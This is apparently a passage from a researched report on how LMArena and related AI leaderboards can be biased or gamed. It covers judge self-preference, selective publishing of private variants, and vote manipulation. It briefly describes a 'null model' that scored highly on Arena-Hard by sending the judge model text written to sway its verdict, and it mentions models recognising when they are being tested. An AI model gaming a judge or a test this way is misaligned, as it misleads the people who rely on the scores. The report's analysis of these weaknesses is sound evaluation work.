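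*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, found a more consistent pattern, in which every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Showing or hiding the models' names changed this bias by only about 8%. Arena-Hard also hides the names, but this result suggests that doing so offers little protection against the bias.

Judges can also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues never let a model judge its own answers, but let it judge those of another model in its family. They compared how much support the same answers received from different judges. Qwen answers, for example, got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. The lift averaged 6.7 points and ranged from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Keeping the answers fixed was essential because comparing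 a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families mixes bias with answer quality. That comparison had made the Qwen judge look very biased, mainly because Qwen's answers were good, and the Yi judge look unbiased, because Yi's answers were weak.

Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from the same family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per word, as text from other families, and controlling for predictability shrank the estimated family effect by 61%. But familiarity is probably not the whole explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own programming answers when the comparison was limited to the most predictable texts. Self-preference also grew with answer length on both a medical and a programming benchmark.

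*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the research on self-preference and concludes that the effect is real but small and uneven, and due largely to style. The studies it reviews put the family effect at 3 to 12 percentage points. That is small compared with the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Vicuna, but large enough to change the order of models with close scores, such as Nemotron and GPT-4o, which are 5.7 points apart.

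In Arena-Hard, the baseline can also come from the same developer as the judge. Version 0.1 used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers with those of another GPT-4 release. If GPT-4 Turbo favoured its own family, it would have marked down every outside model, while OpenAI's models would have been compared with the baseline on equal terms. LMSYS warned that such a bias might have raised GPT-4 Turbo's own score. The same problem could arise in version 2.0, where Gemini 2.5 judges creative writing against a Gemini 2.0 Flash baseline and GPT-4.1 can judge hard prompts against an o3-mini baseline.

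### A high score for no answer at all

These biases affect the scores of models that answer the prompt, but *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (October 2024) showed that a system can get a high score without answering it. The paper's "null model" returned the same irrelevant text for every prompt, yet scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, two points below Nemotron. It also got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

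A judge model is more vulnerable than a human voter to answers written to influence the verdict instead of addressing the prompt, because it reads the answers and its own instructions as one stretch of text. No voter would choose such an answer over a real one. Corrections for length and formatting did not prevent this manipulation, because they deal with ordinary differences in style.

The null model is evidence that the benchmark has a weakness, not that any company cheated to get its published score. Anyone who read the null model's answers would notice the trick. But the researchers warned that a dishonest developer could use a language model to write less obvious versions, and they called for benchmarks to add protections against cheating. The Arena team later replaced Arena-Hard's judge, prompts and baseline in version 2.0. The original text may not work on a new judge, but the judge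 still reads answers supplied by the model being tested, so the general risk remains. Publishing the answers with the score would at least let others check them.

### A judge trained on the votes

AutoEval, which Arena introduced on 30 July 2026, should predict Arena's votes better than Arena-Hard does, because its reward model was trained specifically for that task.

If r_new and r_old are the reward model's scores for a new answer and an existing one, the simulated vote is:

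P(voter prefers the new answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_new − r_old)))

If the new answer scores half a point higher, it gets 62% of a vote and the old answer gets 38%. The split therefore reflects how close the two scores are, whereas Arena-Hard's judge must choose one of five verdicts. Using prompts and opposing answers from the live site also avoids two of Arena-Hard's weaknesses, its narrow range of prompts and its single baseline.

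To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score all the new models released after that. The ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the one from human votes, and most of the scores fell within the human confidence intervals. Arena also checked how often AutoEval picked the better model in a pair, using more than 40 models:

| Gap in human votes | AutoEval picks the better model |
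|---|---|
| More than 15 points | 100% of the time |
| More than 10 points | Over 90% of the time |
| Less than 5 points | Human votes cannot separate the models either |

The 0.98 should not be compared directly with Arena-Hard's 0.48. The models that joined the text leaderboard in those months ranged from Granite 4.1 8B to Claude Fable 5, about 200 points apart, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get, as it did in 2024. The results for pairs are more impressive. A 10-point gap corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%, and Arena would need about 9,500 decisive battles to detect that difference if the two models were compared only with each other.

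Even with this accuracy, AutoEval probably could not have determined which of the top two models ranked higher in November 2026, when they were seven points apart. It probably could have distinguished first place from fifteenth, which was 34 points behind.

Arena ran this test itself, and it covered at most three months of new models. Voters' tastes change, and new models make subtler mistakes than the models in older battles, so Arena has to keep retraining the reward model on recent votes. Arena also lists ties and long conversations as difficult cases, because a tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones, and a vote at the end of a long chat may be a reaction to something much earlier.

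## Can a developer raise its rank without a better model?

A developer can climb Arena's leaderboard without making a more capable model. It can test many versions of one model and publish only the one with the highest score. It can train the model on the requests that Arena's visitors type and the answers they like. It can also cheat, for example with dishonest votes. Arena allows developers to test several versions, and training for human preference is standard practice, so a rank gained in either of the first two ways is not necessarily dishonest.

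### Testing many versions and publishing one

A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that a developer tests on Arena under a hidden name. Visitors vote on its answers as they do on any other model's. When the variant has enough votes, Arena tells the developer the score and takes the variant off the site. The public learns the score only if the developer releases that version.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated how many variants each company was testing. Between January and March 2025 they recorded about 5,800 random battles and asked the unnamed models which company had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They attributed 10 to Google, one to the start-up Reka and none to academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for models that read images. Models sometimes misstate who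 made them, so these counts are estimates. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

Arena said it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, as it had helped many other developers, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

Singh and colleagues argued that this was an unstated policy that benefited a few favoured companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models on 1 March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It said that large companies test more variants because they build more models, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for xAI or OpenAI.

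An older policy page, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, describes anonymous tests of unreleased models. But in its reply, Arena promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules did not. A careful reader could have known about private testing, but probably not that a company could test dozens of versions at once.

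### How luck raises the best score

Suppose a developer submits several identical copies of a model under different hidden names. They all have the same true strength, but different visitors vote on each copy, so the scores differ by chance. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will be too high by an average of:

excess = c × s

Here s is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in one score. With v votes it is about 347/√v points (the rule-of-thumb margin of 681/√v divided by 1.96). The factor c is the average of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With two copies and 1,000 votes each, s is 11 points and c is 0.56, so the better score is on average about 6 points too high.

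| Identical copies | c | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena estimated the excess at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. In November 2026, 15 points separated first place from third. Lower down the leaderboard, where scores are closer together, the same luck could move a model up more places.

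Arena also pointed out that the excess shrinks as new votes come in, because new voters don't know which copy was lucky. If the early votes stay in the calculation, the remaining excess is the original excess times the early votes' share of the total. A model chosen from 27 copies with 3,000 votes each starts out 13 points too high. The excess falls to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes and about 1 point after 27,000. The problem is therefore worst in the days after a release, when the press and customers watch the score most closely.

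In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the live site without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores did not really differ. With margins of about 20 points, a gap of 17 is indeed unremarkable, but the objection doesn't address the complaint that a developer could publish the higher score and discard the lower one.

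### When the variants really differ

Most private variants differ from one another. Near the end of development, a company often has several candidates that do well on different tasks, and it has to choose one. Singh and colleagues submitted two such candidates for Aya-Vision-32B. The candidates scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them, although the intervals were wide enough that part of the gap may be due to chance.

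Suppose a developer tests ten variants on Arena, their true strengths have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each collects 3,000 votes. The highest score will be about 25 points above the average variant's true strength. About 21 of those points reflect a real difference in how much voters like the variants, and the other 4 are luck that will disappear with fresh votes.

The two sides disagree most about these lasting gains. Arena says that helping developers find their best model is "a good thing" and what a benchmark should do. Singh and colleagues say that the variant with the highest Arena score may simply suit Arena's voters best. A company that tests several variants can choose the top scorer, so it can rank above a rival that submits only one, even if its models are weaker on average. Arena is right that votes for the chosen variant are real votes. Whether the variant is also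 better at people's tasks depends on how well votes track usefulness, which the selection process doesn't test.

The size of the effect is also disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported two inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. The formula above supports this objection, since a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and 100 points from 10 variants requires about 65. Only the developers and Arena know how much real variants differ.

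### Unequal votes and data

A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model, so it learns more about what visitors ask when its models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of battles in one day, while the highest daily share for Reka was 3.3%.

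Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the data, and that the paper's much lower figure for open-source models left out models with downloadable weights, such as Llama. The paper's figures for these two groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the numbers and disagree mainly about which models to call open. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them.

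A developer whose models appear often in Arena benefits by collecting more user prompts, and running private variants lets it collect even more. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Frequent appearances don't directly raise a score, because Arena gives less weight to battles between frequently shown pairs.

Old prompts are useful to a developer because some of them recur. In a sample of 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth of the prompts each month were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with a large sample of one month's prompts therefore already has some of the prompts that will be used to test its models the next month.

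### Models that quietly disappear

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. They included about 88% of models with downloadable weights, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones.

Retirement matters because a model without new battles keeps a score based on the prompts and voters it had while active. If visitors later ask more coding questions, a retired model that is good at coding cannot benefit. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the researchers changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Retiring one model at that point also changed the final order of the others.

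They also warned that if retirement left two groups of models with no battles between them, the Bradley-Terry method could not rank one group against the other. The mathematics is correct, but they demonstrated it with invented battles and did not show that Arena's records had split this way. Arena agreed in its reply to mark retired models, and in its LMArena policy of May 2025 it promised a public list of them from 15 June that year.

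### Does training on Arena data help?

To test how much Arena data could help a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | Equivalent lead over Llama | MMLU |
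|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 point | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the score on the knowledge test MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena.

Arena objected that the experiment measured a judge model's verdicts on a fixed test, so it could not show a 112% gain with human voters. This objection is strong, because NVIDIA's training raised Nemotron by 260 rating points on Arena-Hard, but Arena's voters rated it only 21 points above its starting model.

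The MMLU result is also weak evidence that the training only taught the model to suit Arena. Answering multiple-choice questions takes different skills from holding a conversation, so a model could become much better at helping users without any change in its MMLU score. To settle the question, the experiment needed a separate test of open-ended tasks, with prompts that did not come from Arena. The experiment does show that Arena data helps developers get a high Arena-Hard score, even without careful tuning.

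### The two Mavericks

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena, but Meta had submitted a different version from the one it released. Users who tried the released model were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it.

Arena said that Meta had customised the submitted version, labelled "Experimental", to appeal to voters and should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 battles for public review and said it was adding the released version to the site.

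Visitors did prefer the experimental version's answers, so its score didn't depend on fake votes. Part of its appeal was its manner, since it fell in the ranking when the Arena team corrected for positive tone. The score was misleading because it appeared under the name of a model that people could download, but the download was a different model.

### What Arena has changed

Since Llama 4, Arena has tightened its rules on matching the tested model to the released one. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score listed shortly before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model. The developer must also release the model within two weeks of the score and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days.

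Arena has also begun to label scores that may be inflated by selection. In May 2025 it said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. On 18 September 2025, it introduced a broader "preliminary" tag for any model that was first tested anonymously and then released. The tag stays until the model has "enough" votes from after the release, but the number isn't specified in the current policy.

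The tag warns readers about luck, which fresh votes gradually remove. It does not tell them how many variants the developer tried, and it cannot remove the lasting gain from choosing the variant that Arena's voters like best. Arena has adopted only some of the changes that Singh and colleagues asked for:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena shares these scores only with the developer, which can withdraw a variant |
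| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, with no published limit |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list |

Arena's policy on data sharing has become less open. In May 2025, Arena promised that from July it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it. In its current policy, Arena says only that it releases "a fraction" of its data.

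### Dishonest votes, prompts and submissions

Choosing and tuning both rely on honest voters. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) examines how far cheating could move a model in the rankings. The study used a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and did not interfere with the live site.

One study examined three kinds of manipulation. In dishonest voting, people vote to help a chosen model instead of for the better answer. They can do this even in battles without that model, by voting against its close rivals. In selective prompting, people vote honestly but ask mostly about subjects or in languages that suit the model. In strategic submission, someone adds copies of other models that the chosen model beats more easily than its rivals do. All three exploit the way the Bradley-Terry fit rewards a model for its average result against the whole field.

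The researchers allowed up to 10,000 manipulated votes or prompts, about a tenth of the data, and up to ten added copies:

| Method | Largest rise | How common large rises were |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest voting, with scores recalculated after each vote | 20 places | 23 of 55 models rose more than 10 places |
| Dishonest voting, by a simpler rule | 15 places | 21 of 55 rose more than 10 places |
| Selective prompting | 15 places | Several models reached the top five |
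| Strategic submission | 15 places | Most rises were between 1 and 7 places |
| Submission and prompting together | 45 places | 9 of 55 rose more than 10 places |

The 45-place rise was an extreme case and involved no dishonest votes. Most models moved ten places or fewer, even when the researchers combined the two methods.

### What makes manipulation feasible

A model's rank is easiest to raise when several rivals are just above it, because a few extra points then move it past all of them. In the researchers' analysis of dishonest voting, the best predictor of a model's rise was the number of models up to 50 points ahead of it. Models very close to the top were harder to move up, partly because they had more votes.

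Dishonest voters also have to identify the models they are judging. Fleisig and colleagues could do this with more than 80% precision for models with downloadable weights and roughly 40–50% for proprietary models, which is still better than chance. Their main results assume perfect identification, so real voters would have less effect. Selective prompting and strategic submission don't require identifying a hidden model.

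A large number of votes gives a leaderboard the most protection, because the number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. A rise of two or three places usually took less than 2% of all votes, or up to 2,000 in this dataset. On the text leaderboard, which had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, 2% would be about 184,000 votes, and the 10% used for the largest rises would be 920,000. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have vote counts closer to the one in the experiment, so they are easier targets.

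These totals concern climbs of several places. Two models that are almost level can change order after a handful of votes.

### Defences

Arena has several protections against dishonest voting. Its May 2025 policy lists automatic bot checks on every chat and vote, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and a delay before publication so that staff can deal with problems. In July 2025 it began using a language model to find prompts meant to make a model reveal its identity. Arena discards those conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes.

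That month it also strengthened its filter for repeated prompts. The filter keeps only a limited number of battles for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. This makes it harder to flood the site with one favourable question and reduces the advantage of knowing last month's popular prompts. The filter for unusual voting patterns followed in September 2025.

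Fleisig and colleagues also suggest that Arena could require voters to log in and look for people whose votes keep helping the same model. It could stop people from viewing many battles and voting only on the ones they care about. It could counter selective prompting by sorting prompts into groups by language or subject and giving each group a fixed weight, so that submitting many prompts of one kind would not give that kind more weight. A careful group that manipulates only some of its votes would still be hard to catch.

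The simplest defence against strategic submission is to refuse to list many similar models at once. Arena's current policy is to list only models from their original developers, which should stop an outsider from listing copies of someone else's model, but a developer could still release several near-copies of its own.

The researchers also tested a change to the calculation. It gives the wins of a model ranked r-th the weight:

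w = (1 − β) + β/r

When β is 0, all wins count equally, as they do now. At 0.75, the setting they preferred, a win by the top model still counts in full, but a win by the tenth-ranked model counts as 0.325 of a win. This gives weak models, and copies of them, less influence on other models' scores.

This idea comes from elections. Kiribati has used a voting rule that resembles the Bradley-Terry ranking, and politicians there have entered extra candidates to help an ally. Nauru uses a version with declining weights, where the same tactics seem to work much less well.

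On the Arena data, the new weights cut the largest rise due to strategic submission from 15 places to 8. But the average rise grew slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the weights offer little protection against small manipulations. They also have the drawback of changing the ranking when nobody is cheating.

### Has anyone done it?

Neither Singh and colleagues nor Fleisig and colleagues report a real case of a developer rigging votes, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Singh and colleagues did not look for dishonest voting, because Arena removes suspicious votes from the data it releases and outsiders cannot see the original records. Fleisig and colleagues tested only whether votes could be rigged. Arena described the voters it began to exclude in September 2025 as voting arbitrarily, which suggests carelessness more than an organised campaign.

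In the documented cases, developers chose among many privately tested variants or tuned a model to appeal to voters. Meta did both. It tested more private variants than any other company in early 2025, and it submitted a version of Maverick tuned for voters. These methods need no fake accounts and work on a leaderboard of any size, so a developer with the money to build many variants has little reason to risk rigging votes.

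### Who pays Arena

Arena now earns money from some of the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and that the income is not recurring, so a large customer unhappy with Arena could cut its spending quickly.

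LMArena (2026) also announced a $150 million investment round in January that valued the company at $1.7 billion. On 8 October it announced another $200 million, at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* also reports. The announcements don't list any of the leaderboard's leading developers as investors, so the direct conflict of interest comes from Arena's customers.

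In the October announcement, which IT之家 quotes in Chinese, Arena said that fixed benchmarks fail once models recognise that they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Arena presents itself as that party, and it has rules that apply to every developer. For instance, once it begins testing a public model, it does not stop at the developer's request, and it publishes the score whatever the result.

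Arena's main safeguard is openness. It publishes its ranking software, its policy and a log of changes, which outsiders can use to check the calculation. But because it publishes only part of the data, they cannot check which votes it discarded, how often it showed each model or how many private variants a developer tried. No published evidence shows that paying customers receive higher scores.

A customer could still gain an advantage even if Arena did not favour it. The paid service gives developers detailed feedback on what Arena's users like and dislike about their models, which is what a company needs to tune its next model for the vote. Developers that cannot afford the service have to work from the data that Arena releases for free.

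## Do higher-ranked models help people more?

The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigns different models to people with the same task and measures how the task turns out. For the letter to the landlord, a researcher would randomly split a large number of tenants into two groups, give one a highly ranked model and the other a lower-ranked one, and count how many in each group had a working boiler two weeks later, regardless of how much anyone liked the letter.

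Such a trial needs many people. If 50% of tenants get their boiler repaired with the lower-ranked model and 55% with the higher-ranked one, detecting this difference at the 5% level with 80% power takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05², or about 1,560 tenants in each group. Each of these 3,120 results would take two weeks to collect, compared with one click for an Arena vote.

A few researchers have measured how well people do with different models. They did not choose the models by Arena rank, so their findings can only be compared with the leaderboard afterwards. Comparisons between the leaderboard and other tests are more common, but they are less direct evidence of how much a model helps people.

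### Do Arena scores agree with other tests?

Over a wide range, Arena's voters rank models much as tests of knowledge or coding would. These are ranks among the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard on 22 November 2026:

| Family | Ranks, from the smallest or oldest model to the largest or newest |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, by size | 8B: 354th; 70B: 300th; 405B: 252nd |
| Claude Opus, by release | 3: 268th; 4: 153rd; 4.1: 92nd; 4.5: 54th; 4.6: 13th |
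| Gemini, by release | 1.5 Pro: 265th; 2.5 Pro: 95th; 3 Pro: 24th; 4 Carbon: 1st |

Any test on which larger and newer models do better will correlate strongly with this order.

OpenAI's models fit the pattern less well. GPT-5 (High) ranked 113th, behind a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o at 101st. Yet when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software bugs, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o. Some reasoning models also ranked below non-reasoning versions from the same family. For example, Olmo 3.1 32B Think was 312th, and the Instruct version was 257th. Voters may have had good reasons, since extra reasoning helps little on easy questions, but a coding team that used the overall ranking to choose between GPT-5 and GPT-4o would have chosen badly.

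Agreement also weakens when all the models are close in strength. If r is the correlation across all models, and a smaller group's scores vary only u times as much, the correlation within the group is approximately:

r_group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If two measures have a correlation of 0.95 across all models, the correlation would be 0.52 in a group of models whose scores vary a fifth as much, and 0.29 in a group whose scores vary a tenth as much. A developer can therefore truthfully report that Arena agrees almost perfectly with another test, even if the two barely agree on which of this year's best models is better. These figures assume that the two measures are related in the same way, with the same amount of scatter, throughout the range.

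This matters more as the top models' scores get closer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a section on the convergence of frontier models' performance. On Arena, the top 15 text models were within 34 points of one another in November.

### Trials that measured people's results

The clearest evidence that stronger models help people more comes from a study of professional translators. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 translators complete a total of 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or no model. For every tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model, translators finished 12.3% faster and received grades 0.18 standard deviations higher. Less skilled translators gained the most speed.

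Merali repeated the experiment in 2025 with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. At that rate, a three-hour task takes about 14 minutes less with a model that is a year newer. The saving was smaller for tasks in which the model had to use tools.

Both results support the broad order of the leaderboard, because models trained with more computation or released later tend to rank higher. They provide little evidence about models released a few weeks apart, for which the expected time saving would be a minute or two.

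Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested with programmers whether people's liking for a model predicts how much it helps them, which neither experiment did. In their study, *The RealHumanEval*, 243 people solved coding problems, some with a model that completed their code as they typed and some with a chat model. The researchers measured people's productivity across seven models and, as signs of preference, recorded how often people accepted a model's suggestions or copied its code.

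People were more productive with models that scored higher on standard coding tests, although a large gap in scores did not produce an equally large gap in productivity. But signs that people preferred a model, such as accepting its suggestions, did not correlate with how well they performed. A programmer might accept many short, plausible suggestions that save little time, or accept one and spend the next ten minutes fixing it.

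This is serious evidence against treating preference as a measure of usefulness, but accepting a suggestion differs from casting an Arena vote. An Arena voter compares two complete answers, while a programmer sees one suggestion and may accept it intending to edit it. Seven models are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of failure. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone with symptoms, and 1,298 members of the British public had to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use any source they would normally use at home.

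| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure, even though the models had the medical knowledge. Users often left out important symptoms, and when a model suggested several conditions, they did not reliably pick the right one.

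In November 2026, Arena ranked the oldest listed version of GPT-4o 236th, Llama 3 70B 316th and Command R+ 327th. Even GPT-4o, the highest-ranked of the three, gave people in this experiment no measurable advantage over an ordinary search. All three models are now old, and a newer one might ask about the missing symptoms without prompting. If so, votes on first replies may not reflect the improvement, because a question can look less helpful than an answer.

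People can also be wrong about whether a tool helped them at all. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation group METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

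AI agents have improved greatly since early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant. They were experts doing their own work, and they judged the tool after finishing each task. Arena's voters have much less information. However, the developers had to compare their speed with and without AI, which may be harder than choosing between two answers.

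### Professionals compare finished work

As evidence, a blind comparison by professionals falls between a vote and a measured result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses this method. Professionals from 44 occupations, averaging 14 years' experience, turned pieces of their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a slide deck. A model and a human professional each did the task. Another expert in the occupation then compared the two results without knowing which was the model's.

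Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the benchmark launched. The experts judged its work as good as or better than the human's in just under half of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 came second, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was well behind both. Arena's voters also put Opus 4.1 first among the three, but they placed Gemini 2.5 Pro (95th in November 2026) above GPT-5 (113th). This comparison is weak evidence for or against the idea that higher-ranked models help people more, especially as Arena lists several configurations of the same models.

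Even expert judges were influenced by appearance. Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5's strength was accuracy. Rewarding layout need not be a mistake, since it is part of the job in a slide deck. But the experts judged the work before anyone had used it, so they could tell whether a legal brief looked sound but not whether it would win the case.

Experts are slow and expensive, so some later versions of the test don't use them. GDPval-AA, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, uses the same kind of tasks but has a judge model choose between two models' work. It therefore has the same problems as Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model. In September 2026, Arena reported that judge models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those responses.

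### Votes cast while working

Collecting votes while people work is another way to make them reflect usefulness more closely. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *Copilot Arena*, an extension for a popular code editor. When a programmer paused, it offered two completions from different models, and the programmer pressed a key to insert one of them. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected over 11,000 choices.

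The resulting ranking differed from those of earlier tests, including Arena's. The researchers attributed the difference to more realistic work, in which models had to fit new code into an existing, often long, file instead of answering a self-contained question. Preferences were fairly consistent across programming languages but varied considerably with the type of task.

Copilot Arena recorded a programmer's choice of completion when they inserted it, before they had run the code. Programmers have a reason to choose carefully, since they have to work with the code they insert, but the RealHumanEval result applies directly to choices of this kind. The Copilot Arena ranking is therefore better evidence of what programmers want in an editor than of which model saves them time.

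Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended head-to-head comparison to agents that operate a computer. *Computer Agent Arena* describes their open platform, where two agents compete. They argue that hand-built benchmarks differ greatly from evaluation by users with their own tasks. The team includes Wei-Lin Chiang, one of Arena's founders.

### Agent Arena replaces the vote

Arena itself moved beyond votes on 4 June 2026, when it launched Agent Arena. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as web search or a command line, to do a job in many steps. In Arena's Agent Mode, a visitor gives one agent a job and sees only its work, so there is no second answer to compare.

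The jobs are much larger than most chat requests. In one week, according to Arena (2026), people set 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. The largest categories were these:

| Type of task | Share |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 17.5% |
| Research and lookup | 10.8% |
| Planning and brainstorming | 10.6% |
| Images and video | 10.2% |
| Creating documents | 9.1% |
| Debugging code | 8.9% |

The agents used at least one tool in three-quarters of sessions and wrote an average of about 1,000 lines of code per coding session. One of the longest sessions produced an autopilot for an underwater vehicle, and another produced a live schedule of televised sport.

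Agent Arena assigns a model to each session at random, so a model can't score well merely because experts with well-written requests tend to choose it. This is a major strength, and it provides half of the ideal experiment, in which people with real tasks receive different models by chance.

Arena then estimates how much each model changes the outcome:

effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome across all models

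The second average usually counts every model equally, however many sessions it had, so that a heavily used model doesn't pull the average toward its own score. Suppose three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks. The average is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If the best model had handled 80% of the sessions and the others 10% each, an average over sessions would be 67%, and the best model's effect would be only +3 points.

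These effects, like Arena scores, depend on which other agents or models are being compared. If a fourth agent with an 80% success rate is added, the average rises to 65%, and the effect of the agent with a 70% success rate falls from +10 to +5. Arena also gives more weight to recent sessions to keep the ranking current as models join and people's tasks change.

### What Agent Arena first measured

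For the first leaderboard, Arena averaged each model's effects on five signals:

| Signal | What counted in the model's favour |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task was "approve", not "disapprove" |
| Praise versus complaint | The user's messages contained more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | The user accepted the agent's fix after a correction |
| Bash recovery | After a failed command, the agent needed few attempts to get one to work |
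| Tool hallucination | The agent did not call a tool that does not exist |

File downloads were not among the new leaderboard's five scored signals, although Arena's changelog at launch listed them, along with disapprovals and retries, as examples of what it measured. Arena did record more than 50,000 downloads in the week, and a download is a reasonable sign that someone means to use the work.

The first three signals depend on how the user reacts, and the last two depend on technical events that the user may never notice, so two-fifths of the headline score came from how smoothly the agent worked. Fewer failed commands probably save time, but an agent can reach a wrong conclusion without producing an error message.

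Confirmed success is the closest of the five to usefulness, because the user has seen the finished work and may have opened the spreadsheet or run the program. But it still depends on which users click to approve or disapprove. In an invented example, agent X completes 60 of 100 tasks and agent Y completes 50. X's users click half the time whether it succeeds or fails, which gives 30 approvals and 20 disapprovals, or 60% approval. Y's users also click after half of its successes, but most leave in frustration without clicking when it fails, so Y gets 25 approvals and only 10 disapprovals. Y's approval rate is 71%, higher than X's even though Y completed fewer tasks.

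Random assignment does not prevent this bias, because the model affects who stays to give a verdict. The size of the bias depends on how differently people behave after good and bad work. Arena could estimate it by seeking verdicts from a random sample of users who had not given one.

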